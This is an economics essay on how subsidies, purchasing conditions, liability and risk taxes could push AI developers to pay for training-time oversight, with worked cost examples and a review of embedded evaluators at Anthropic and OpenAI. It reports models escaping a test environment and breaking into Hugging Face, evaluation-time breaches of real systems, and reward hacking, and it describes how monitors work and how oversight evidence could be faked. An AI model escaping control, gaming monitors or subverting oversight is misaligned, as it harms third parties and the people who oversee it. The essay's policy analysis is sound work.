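# Subsidies, procurement conditions and liability pricing as incentives for costly AI oversight

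## Why developers buy too little oversight

Training-time oversight means checking and correcting an AI model's behaviour during training. People, other models or both can do the checking. The developer supplies the money, computing power and time, but much of the benefit, a lower chance of a serious accident, goes to people who have no dealings with the developer. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on outsiders an externality, and they expect companies to buy too little of anything when much of the benefit goes to others.

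Governments, customers and insurers can make oversight worth a developer's money without ordering it, by subsidising it, making it a condition of purchase, tying legal liability to it, or charging careful developers less for insurance. Frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, already do some oversight unprompted. The incentives matter for the further oversight that developers leave out even though it would be worth more to society than it costs.

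### What the work consists of

Human review is the oldest form of oversight. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they preferred. This works less well once the answers become too hard for the reviewers to judge, a problem studied in the field of scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two standard definitions of the field. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as using limited human supervision effectively in training, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills.

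One approach is to split the judgement among specialists, who can often rule out a wrong answer even when they cannot pick the right one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to combine many of these partial verdicts with a few that identify the right answer, to score and train systems on tasks that no single expert could mark.

In model-assisted review, a reviewer works with an AI helper, or a cheaper model reads everything a stronger one produces and passes suspicious cases to a person. Adding a person does not guarantee better oversight. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. It also warns that compulsory human oversight can give false assurance when reviewers cannot do the checking. A developer's spending on reviewers is therefore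 a poor guide to how much safety they add.

Developers can also run extra evaluations during training to test the model for problems such as deception or reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task). If the results are bad, they may correct or halt training.

### What it costs

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* contains the best public figure for a real practice. OpenAI published it in August 2026, a month after some of its models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

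OpenAI's new monitoring works in stages. Small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, a fragment of a word) and pass anything worrying to larger automated investigators that cost more to run. These examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If a critical breach looks likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI requires this process whenever its more capable models use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward).

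OpenAI estimates that safety monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for monitored inference, with wide variation between workloads. Inference means running a model rather than updating it. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference, because the model has to attempt tasks many times before there is anything to reward. Inference is only part of the training bill, so monitoring raises the total by less than 20%. On a hypothetical training run with $250m of monitored inference, monitoring would cost about $50m. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring.

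Oversight can also delay development. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It gave no dollar figure for the lost time, which may well have cost more than the monitoring. It also increased the compute it uses to understand how its systems reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

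A developer may also have to give up some performance. Current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor that reads it catches much more than one that sees only actions and outputs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that a smaller model reasoning at length could do about as well as a larger one reasoning briefly and was easier to monitor, but used more compute. The paper calls this sacrifice, whether in compute or in slightly lower capability, a "monitorability tax".

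None of this shows what the more ambitious methods would cost. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable-oversight protocols in production, so there is no production cost to cite. OpenAI's monitors look for break-ins and cheating. Checking whether a model's difficult work is sound is harder and probably more expensive.

### Where the benefit goes

Developers get some commercial benefit from spending on oversight. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that much safety work is hard to separate from product quality. For example, a firm that stops its models from making things up will win customers. Competition alone should therefore lead developers to take a good deal of care over frequent, small failures that annoy paying users. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, sees the real shortfall in rare and very large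 accidents that hurt people other than customers.

Those victims aren't customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere. One of Trout's examples is a model that copies itself onto other companies' servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Because the model is still being tested, there may be no product to boycott. The Hugging Face breach was a mild version of this, in which the victim was another company and the models were unreleased. Unless a court makes the developer pay, the victims bear most of the harm.

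Courts, in turn, can collect only what a company has. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it could not pay for the full harm it might cause; the part it cannot pay gives it no financial reason to take care. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, thinks this is true of every AI company if the catastrophe is big enough, and offers Hurricane Katrina's estimated $125bn in damage as a yardstick. Trout is less worried. He takes $20bn, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, and compares it with the accounts of 2025. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each absorb such a bill. Many startups plausibly could not, and for OpenAI and Anthropic much would depend on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. (For companies growing this fast, 2025 figures age quickly.)

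The two disagree less than it seems, since they have accidents of different sizes in mind. But Trout also argues that the judgment-proof model is too simple. His intuition, which he presents as such, is that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20bn in cash against an accident, so other pressures must matter more. Yet he cites studies of environmental liability that find strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect, so it would be a mistake to drop the model, at least for smaller firms.

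The pressure Friedman describes is mostly competitive. Compute used for oversight can't go into the next model, so a rival that skips oversight gets there sooner. He calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which every firm might prefer a slower and safer race but none can trust the others to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raises the same concern about a safeguard that runs after release. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says the classifiers that block bioweapon-related output account for close to 5% of inference costs for some models, and worries that companies will remove them to save money. Fortune (2025) quoted a clause in OpenAI's safety framework that allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

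The events of August 2026 are mixed evidence on whether competition reduces oversight. OpenAI paused and took on the overhead, so competition does not eliminate oversight, but it acted after its models had broken into another company. Anthropic had by then found that its own models had breached real-world systems during evaluations, as Axios reported, and it still said that it did not need to slow down. Its safeguards may have been better, but outsiders cannot easily tell, including competitors deciding whether to match them.

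Finally, rivals can copy safety research. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, calls this the appropriability problem: one firm pays for a breakthrough, and when it shares the result, its competitors can use it for free. He holds up Volvo as a model because it effectively gave away the three-point seat belt in 1959. The problem affects inventing oversight methods more than using them. OpenAI's spending on monitoring does not help its rivals, but a published design for the monitoring system might save them a lot of work. Because the research also has a large upfront cost, Trout expects firms to do too little of it.

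Arbel cites OpenAI's public commitment to give its safety team 20% of the compute it had secured (a figure unrelated to the 20% monitoring overhead). By his account, the team received 1% to 2%. Because OpenAI had ample capital, he attributes the shortfall to how the company spent each additional dollar rather than to a lack of money. The shortfall fits the copying and racing explanations equally well.

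### Orders and incentives

A mandate orders a developer to act and punishes it for failing to, while an incentive leaves the decision with the developer and changes what that decision is worth. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A law requiring this would be a mandate, while a government agency paying more for models that came with the documents would be an incentive. Some proposals mix the two. Trout's would legally require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, but leave insurers to press for better safety through their prices and terms.

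The case for incentives is partly political. Arbel sees little political support in the United States for mandates on AI companies, and thinks nobody yet knows enough about AI safety to write good ones. Friedman adds that regulators have less expertise than the companies and move more slowly. But a developer can turn an incentive down. It can also collect a reward for oversight it would have done anyway, in which case the reward produces no extra oversight, or "additionality".

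Four incentives are available:

- A subsidy, where a public body pays part of the cost in cash, tax credits or computing time.
- A purchasing condition, where a customer (usually a government) buys only from developers that can show the oversight took place. The reward is the profit on the contract.
- A liability rule, which fixes what a developer owes after an accident and can make the amount depend on the precautions it took.
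- An insurance price, where the insurer charges less to a developer whose expected losses are lower.

Their effects add up, so one inequality covers them all. A developer adopts a piece of oversight if

C ≤ S + K + L + P

where C is the oversight cost, S the subsidy, K the contract profit gained, L the liability avoided and P the premium saved. C should be net of any improvement to the product, since the developer would pay for that part anyway. K is profit, not revenue, and only on contracts that the developer would otherwise have lost. L is the fall in the damages it expects to pay out of its own pocket. (A tax on risk would add one more term, the tax avoided.)

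Each saving can appear only once in the sum. The most likely mistake is to count the same saving in both L and P. Once an insurer has agreed to pay the damages, a safer model saves the insurer money, and the developer gets that saving only if its premium falls.

### A running example

In a hypothetical case, a developer can buy extra oversight for $50m. Its model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $20bn of harm to outsiders, and the oversight would lower that chance to 0.6%. The developer can pay at most $5bn in damages.

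| | Society as a whole | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $20bn | $5bn |
| Expected loss avoided (0.4% of that) | $80m | $20m |
| Cost of the oversight | $50m | $50m |
| Net result | gain of $30m | loss of $30m |

The developer declines. In the inequality, C is $50m, L is $20m and the other three terms are zero, which leaves a gap of $30m. Society's net gain is also $30m, but only by coincidence. The gap is the smallest incentive that would change the developer's mind, and it would stay at $30m even if the accident did $100bn of harm.

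Now suppose the developer insures the whole $5bn at a premium equal to the expected payout. The premium is $50m without the oversight and $30m with it, so P is $20m and L falls to zero. The oversight still saves the developer $20m, as it did without insurance. Adding the premium saving to the earlier liability saving would give $40m, twice the true figure.

The example assumes that the developer cares only about expected money, that a court would always take the full $5bn, and that the accident would cost it nothing else. Without those assumptions, it would buy the oversight if it stood to lose at least $12.5bn, because 0.4% of $12.5bn is $50m. Future profits could make up part of that sum, and Trout faults the simple judgment-proof model for leaving them out. A developer that could pay the whole $20bn would also buy the oversight if it expected to pay for at least 62.5% of the harm. It would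 not buy it if victims failed to prove their case often enough to bring its expected share below that.

Competition and copying both make the problem worse than the table shows. If the delay also shifted $20m of profit to a rival, the developer's gap would grow to $50m, but society would lose little from the shift because the rival would gain most of what the developer lost. If rivals could copy the method to make their own models safer, the benefit to society would rise above $80m while the developer's share stayed at $20m.

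## Choosing what to measure and reward

A funder, customer or insurer can reward only what it can observe. In the running example, $50m of oversight cuts the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.6%, but none of them can observe that drop. They have to pay for something visible that tends to accompany lower risk, and the developer then has a reason to produce the visible thing as cheaply as it can.

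### Inputs, process and results

Inputs are what a developer spends on oversight. Process covers the procedures it follows and the documents it can produce. Results are what the overseers catch and what they miss.

| Measure | Who can observe it | Cheapest way to fake it | Link to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: reviewer hours, supervision compute | The developer, or an auditor with its payroll and compute logs | Relabel ordinary product testing as oversight | Loose |
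| Process: written procedures, signed attestations | Anyone who gets the documents | Write the procedures and ignore them | Loose, unless someone compares paper with practice |
| Results in tests: share of planted faults caught | A tester with access to the training system | Learn to recognise the planted faults | Close, if they resemble real ones |
| Results in use: incidents after release | The developer first, then victims | Avoid looking, or keep quiet | Direct, but the worst accidents are very rare |

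Compute is the easiest input to check, because machines log it. For example, an auditor could confirm OpenAI's 20% estimate for monitoring. But a payer who reimbursed that compute would be paying for detectors to run, with no assurance that anyone responds to their alarms.

Federal buyers who ask for documents and insurers who send questionnaires both rely on process. Documents are easy to collect but hard to judge, and a buyer who checks only that a risk report exists would miss flaws in its evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found such flaws when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report (METR, 2026). Anthropic had, for example, counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low, but it thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this, and on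 that evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

The public version of a document can also differ from the private one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible.

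A more direct test is to plant a known fault in the training record, such as an episode in which the model tampers with its own tests, and see whether the overseers flag it. Testers also have to count false alarms, because an overseer who flags every episode would catch every planted fault.

Incidents after release are what oversight is meant to prevent, but they are a poor basis for payment. In the running example, the developer avoids an accident 99% of the time without the extra oversight and 99.4% of the time with it. Someone who initially put the chance that the developer had bought the oversight at 50% should raise it only to 50.1% after seeing no accident. A prize for a clean record would have to be $7.5bn to close the developer's $30m gap, because the oversight raises the chance of winning by only 0.4 percentage points, and the payer would nearly always have to hand it over. A fine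 after an accident avoids that expense, but the developer can pay only so much. Smaller incidents are common enough to count, but the developer usually learns of them first, and rewarding a low count gives it a reason to stop looking.

### Paying for one task at the expense of another

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied an employer whose worker has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. With one measured task and one unmeasured task, the best bonus per unit of measured work is

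b = V₁ − d × V₂

V₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work, V₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and d is the amount of unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra measured unit. The worker adds measured work until the effort of the last unit equals the bonus. Each extra unit therefore gains the employer V₁ and loses it d × V₂. If the loss is larger than the gain, any bonus does harm and a flat salary is better. (This is the version for a worker indifferent to risk. If the worker dislikes risk and luck affects the measured output, the bonus should be smaller still.)

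A flat salary works only if the worker will do a reasonable amount of the unmeasured task without a bonus. Frontier developers do some oversight unprompted, so a badly aimed reward could displace it. Work on either task may also help with the other, in which case d is negative and a stronger bonus makes sense.

A hypothetical review team has 1,000 hours to look for serious faults, which occur in 2% of training episodes. A careful review takes 30 minutes and catches 80% of them; a quick one takes 10 minutes and catches 20%. On a flat salary, the team reviews carefully. The developer then offers the team $20 per reviewed episode, perhaps because a funder also pays the developer by the episode.

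| | Careful reviews | Quick reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes reviewed | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Real faults in those episodes | 40 | 120 |
| Real faults caught | 32 | 24 |
| Bonus at $20 per episode | $40,000 | $120,000 |
| Bonus at $2,500 per planted fault caught | $40,000 | $30,000 |

The team triples its bonus by switching to quick reviews, and catches a quarter fewer faults. The last row replaces the episode bonus with a payment for catching faults that a tester has planted in 1% of episodes. Now careful work pays better. (Paying for the percentage caught would be a mistake, since the team could review a handful of episodes perfectly and stop.)

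The reward then works only if the planted faults are realistic. If they are so crude that a quick review catches 60% of them, the quick team finds 36 and earns $90,000 but still catches only 24 real faults. The same problem arises with automated overseers, because a developer can train a monitor on the kind of fault it expects the tester to use. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, has a similar worry about the alignment benchmarks that companies report, because outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them.

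### Outside observers inside the companies

Suppose a payer offers the $30m that closes the gap in the running example, and the developer could fake the evidence for $2m. Honest oversight would leave the developer no better off, while faking would leave it $28m ahead unless an inspector caught it and the payer withheld the money. The inspector would have to catch about 93% of fakes to make faking unprofitable. Adding a $30m fine would lower that to about 47%. Doubling the reward would have the same effect, because the developer would have more to lose, but it would cost the payer another $30m.

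An outside inspector is unlikely to catch 93% of fakes if the developer chooses what to send. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under roughly those conditions. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but a payer would want more assurance than the company's restraint.

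METR now has better access to Anthropic. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people have company equipment and workspace, and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

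The team's main report came out in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks from mid-August, and drew on about fifteen staff interviews and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. The evaluators could state their main conclusions freely in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. They could disclose this and list what was missing.

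They also used the access to check Anthropic's own account. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An insurer would want this information before setting a premium.

OpenAI followed in November with four groups, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their jobs are closer to training-time oversight than the Anthropic study was:

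- Apollo Research has six people there for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they are looking at whether training encourages models to subvert human control and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR test of its monitors, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
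- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review the tests OpenAI uses after training to detect deception and reward hacking.
- Goodfire is analysing the internals of models to help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Access at OpenAI is narrower than at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its terms are not comparable to the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's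 internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what an OpenAI employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo may report the refusal.

### Could a payer use the reports?

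A government or insurer could use these reports as a warning. If METR reported that OpenAI's monitors had missed serious misbehaviour in a large training run, an insurer could reasonably raise the premium. Using a favourable report to release $30m is harder, because the payer would need to know how much oversight took place and how well it worked. Evaluators have mostly studied other questions. For example, METR's main report at Anthropic was about the speed of research.

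A contract might solve the problem of redaction. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions in METR's report was that the information could help other AI developers. An insurer or government buyer is not a competitor and could sign a confidentiality agreement. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI accepts some confidential readers, though within its own organisation. When a House of Commons committee asked for METR's unredacted report, Anthropic refused. White (2026), writing for Anthropic in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, conceded that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee had nothing to offer in exchange, but a payer could make access to the full report a condition of payment.

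Public findings would still leave out some of the models that matter most. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about such models. The models that broke into Hugging Face were also unreleased. Publication may also be delayed. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix the faults assessors find before the findings are published. That is sensible in security work, but an insurer renewing a policy in the meantime would set the premium without knowing about the fault.

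A buyer choosing between two developers needs results from the same test at both. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came closest, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all taking part in one exercise on the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. Cotra thinks discussion of auditing is ahead of the science, because companies do not yet make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. She is probably right about overall risk, but narrower claims, such as the share of planted faults that a monitor catches, look much easier to standardise.

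### Who pays and chooses the verifier

METR took no payment from Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, though each company supplies computing resources. Paying evaluators properly would not cost much. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came to about half a person-year. Even at a hypothetical $1m per person-year, that is about 1% of the $50m oversight cost in the running example, and a funder or insurer could deduct it from the reward. Governments may contribute too. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic has set a target of 15 December 2026 for a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with funding.

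An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still depend on it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. For a payer, the most serious problem seems to be that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority, because an evaluator that needs the developer's permission to return next year has a reason to be lenient this year, whoever pays its salaries.

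One proposed remedy is for governments to license the verifiers. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested that governments set the outcomes they want and require AI companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. The US nonprofit Fathom promotes a voluntary version built on "independent verification organisations". A state would license them, developers could choose to be assessed by one, and those that passed would get some protection from liability.

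A licensed verifier can lose its licence if it is caught passing bad work. But the developer still chooses the verifier, and will be tempted to pick whichever licensed body is easiest to satisfy. In the faking example, a dishonest developer would still come out $13m ahead on average if the verifier caught only half of all fakes.

The best evidence that auditors' incentives affect their reports comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated a sample of the measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory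 met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their emissions.

A funder or insurer could copy most of that design by choosing the evaluator itself and paying a fee that does not depend on the verdict. Repeating the measurements is harder with AI. An inspector can return to a chimney with another instrument, but reproducing a test of a model may require its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, as Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face pointed out in remarks reported by EconoTimes. Developers guard their weights closely, so the second evaluator, like the first, would probably have to work inside the company, with a fresh set of planted faults that neither the developer nor the first evaluator had seen.

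## Taxing risk or subsidising safety

A government that can verify oversight can encourage developers to adopt it by charging them for the risk that remains or by paying for the work that reduces risk. Either would persuade the developer in the running example to adopt oversight, but the two have very different effects on the public budget and on which models companies train.

### A tax equal to the harm

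The standard way to set the charge comes from the economist Arthur Pigou. A developer adds risk until the benefit of the last unit equals the tax on it (B′ = t), and society wants it to stop where that benefit equals the harm the last unit does to others (B′ = H′). The two stopping points coincide if

t = H′

In the running example, an accident would cause $15bn more harm than the developer could pay for. Each percentage point of accident risk therefore imposes an expected $150m on outsiders, so the right tax is $150m per point. The extra oversight cuts the risk from 1% to 0.6%, which lowers the developer's tax from $150m to $90m.

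The $60m saving more than closes the $30m gap. With the $20m the developer saves in damages, its total saving is $80m, which equals the full benefit to society. The developer spends $50m to save $80m, so its net gain is now $30m, the same as society's.

The developer owes this tax whether or not an accident happens. The tax works even on a judgment-proof firm, because the firm can pay $90m beforehand even though it could never cover the missing $15bn after a disaster.

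A $30m subsidy also closes the gap, with nothing to spare.

### How the tax and the subsidy differ

| | No policy | Tax | $30m subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the developer buy the oversight? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Developer's expected cost (oversight, damages and tax, less subsidy) | $50m | $170m | $50m |
| Effect on the public budget | None | Gains $90m | Loses $30m |
| Cost to society (oversight and expected harm) | $200m | $170m | $170m |

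Under the tax, the developer faces the same $170m cost as society, so it trains the model only if the run will earn more than that. Under the subsidy, it faces a cost of $50m. If the run would earn $100m before these costs, a taxed developer would cancel it, but a subsidised developer would go ahead and make $50m while society as a whole lost $70m.

The $30m subsidy is no worse in this respect than doing nothing, because it only just covers the gap. A larger subsidy would encourage additional risky runs. A $60m subsidy, which pays for the reduction in risk at the same rate as the tax, would lower the developer's cost to $20m, and the developer would go ahead with runs that earned barely more than that.

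The tax can block good projects too. Customers often get more from a product than they pay for it, and other people may benefit as well. If the $100m run also brought $90m of benefits to customers and others, its total benefits would exceed its total costs, but the taxed developer would still cancel it.

A subsidy also goes to developers who would have bought the oversight without it. Suppose ten developers each claim the $30m and five of them are in this group. Taxpayers then pay $300m for five extra cases of oversight, or $60m each, which equals the uncompensated harm that each case prevents. If fewer than half the recipients change their behaviour, the public pays more than it gets back. The tax avoids this problem because a developer that was already careful owes less.

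A regulator setting the tax has to estimate the size of the harm, how much of it the developer could pay, and how much the oversight reduces the chance of an accident. The regulator does not need to know what the oversight costs, because the developer will compare that cost with the tax. A government looking for the smallest subsidy that works does need to know the cost, and the developer has an incentive to exaggerate it.

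A charge with a refund might be easier to administer than a tax on a probability. The regulator could charge $150m for every training run in a certain class and refund $60m for verified oversight. It would still have to estimate the 0.4-point reduction in risk, but only once for the class.

Subsidies are politically easier than taxes, at least in the United States. Arbel thinks politicians can present a tax credit as an investment in American leadership, without asking anyone to vote for restrictions on American companies. A risk tax would face the kind of objection that Tax Foundation's *AI Tax Policy* raises in a debate about jobs. The paper argues that countries that were slow to adopt new technology fell behind, so it is foolish to design policies to slow adoption.

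AI taxes have some political support. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* discusses a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would tax the equity of AI companies and put the shares in a public fund. But the bill is meant to share the wealth, and unless the tax fell when a developer became safer, it would leave the $30m gap in the running example unchanged.

### When the developer and the regulator disagree about risk

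So far, the developer and the regulator have both put the chance of an accident at 1%. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, work out what happens when the developer's estimate is lower than the regulator's.

Their model has one developer, N households and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its system to everyone or test it on a limited group of users, which may reveal how harmful it is. In the second, it releases the system or withdraws it. Without regulation, it releases the system if

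p ≥ χ × E_d(h)

whereas society wants a release only if

p ≥ (N + χ) × E_s(h)

Here p is the price, which the developer sets at the most a user will pay, and h is the harm that one user causes to each household. E_d(h) is the developer's expectation of that harm and E_s(h) is society's. χ (chi) measures how much of the harm reaches the developer. At 0 the developer bears none of it, and at 1 it bears as much as one household. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) fixed χ at 1 in an earlier version of the paper.

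Suppose there are 1,000 households, the price is $100, and each user causes an expected 20 cents of harm to every household. The expected harm totals about $200 per user, so society would block the release, but the developer counts at most 20 cents of that harm and goes ahead.

It also skips the test, because in the model a developer tests only when it is unwilling to release immediately. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of such a test. Their model can explain this release only if Anthropic expected to bear far more than one household's share of the harm, perhaps through its reputation.

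A developer that does test will choose too large a group. Let Λ be the ratio of the expected gain from a later release to the loss on each test user. The developer's Λ is higher than society's because the developer ignores most of the harm that test users do to others and expects good news from the test. The best test size is proportional to Λ^(1/(1−α)), where α, between 0 and 1, describes how the chance of learning something grows with the number of test users. If α is one half, a developer whose Λ is twice society's runs a test four times too large.

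#### Taxing after the harm

One remedy is to tax the developer after harm occurs, by the amount of damage households suffered. This works perfectly if the developer shares society's beliefs and can pay the bill, because each dollar of damage then costs the developer a dollar.

The tax fails when developers are too optimistic about risk. A developer that thinks the system is a quarter as harmful as society does expects a tax of $50 per user, not $200, and releases at $100. If it is wrong, it will pay the full tax, but only after the harm has happened. A developer that sees no risk ignores the tax.

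The tax also fails when the developer has a limited ability to pay, even if everyone agrees about the risk. Suppose the $200 average comes from a 10% chance of $2,000 per user and a 90% chance of nothing. In the model, the tax can't exceed the period's sales revenue, here $100 per user, so the developer expects to pay only $10 per user.

#### Taxing before the harm

The regulator can instead use its own estimate to charge $200 per user in advance. No developer can then make money at a price of $100, whatever it believes, so the harmful release does not happen. If the developer would suffer some of the harm, the exact tax must correct for its beliefs about that share, but the correction disappears when χ is 0.

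Developers' private beliefs are a bigger problem at the testing stage. An optimistic developer expects the test to lead to a profitable release, so it values the test more than society does and wants to test on too many people. The right tax would cancel this difference by charging optimists more. But the regulator cannot observe developers' beliefs, and a developer asked to declare them would feign pessimism to get the lower rate. The regulator must therefore set a single rate based on the average developer, so the most optimistic developers still test on too many people and the more cautious ones on too few.

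In the 2024 revision of their working paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) thought that advance taxes would work under limited liability and objected mainly to their complexity. In the 2026 version, they find that under limited liability these taxes lead to the right decision about release but not about testing. This is probably because taking all of a developer's revenue is enough to stop a release, but a developer may still run too large a test, at no profit, to learn from it.

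#### A limit instead of a tax

Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should cap the number of test users, review the results, and then approve the release or order a withdrawal. In their model, every developer that needs a test wants a larger one than is best for society, so the same cap limits them all and the regulator doesn't need to know what each developer believes.

This argument against incentives is weaker than it first appears. According to a footnote, a large enough payment for choosing the right test size would work just as well. A tax at a uniform rate per user fails, but a lump sum for verified conduct avoids the problem.

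The cap's success also depends on what the model leaves out. In the original working paper, the developer chose both how innovative a system to build and how to test it. Testing with approval did not guarantee the best outcome because the developer could choose badly at the design stage. The later versions drop the design choice. Training-time oversight is a decision about how to build a system, so it falls largely outside the simpler model. The Hugging Face breach also falls outside it because it involved unreleased models.

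The effect of optimism does carry over to the running example. Suppose the developer thinks every risk is a quarter of its true size. It expects the oversight to save it only $5m in damages, so the gap grows to $45m and a $30m subsidy no longer works. Full liability for the $20bn would fail even if the developer could pay, because it would expect to save only $20m. The tax in advance still works, because the $60m saving is based on the regulator's figures. A $50m subsidy also works, because it covers the whole cost and would persuade even a developer that saw no risk.

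All of this assumes the regulator's estimate is right. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that charging for actual damage works well when developers know much more about the risks than regulators do and the two mostly agree. They think this view underlies the American reliance on liability. The European Union's bans and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials before full release) make more sense if developers and regulators disagree.

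### Prices and limits when harm rises steeply

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman gave an older reason for preferring limits. He considered a regulator who must choose between setting a price and setting an amount without knowing what it would cost firms to comply.

Suppose a regulator wants developers to monitor their training runs, and each hour of monitoring costs about the same. If that cost is $20, developers will monitor every hour under a tax of $21 per unmonitored hour, and none under a tax of $19. A small error in setting the tax can therefore cause a large change in behaviour. A rule that at most 5% of hours may go unmonitored gets 95% coverage even if the regulator misjudges the cost.

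How much the mistake matters depends on the harm. If every unmonitored hour does about $20 of damage, a tax of $19 loses very little, because the developer saves nearly as much as others lose. If the damage from each extra hour climbs quickly, losing all the monitoring is a disaster. When both curves are straight lines and the regulator has misjudged the level of costs,

loss from the tax ÷ loss from the limit = (slope of marginal harm ÷ slope of marginal cost)²

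If marginal harm rises five times as steeply as marginal cost, the tax does 25 times as much damage as the limit, and the reverse is true if marginal cost is five times as steep.

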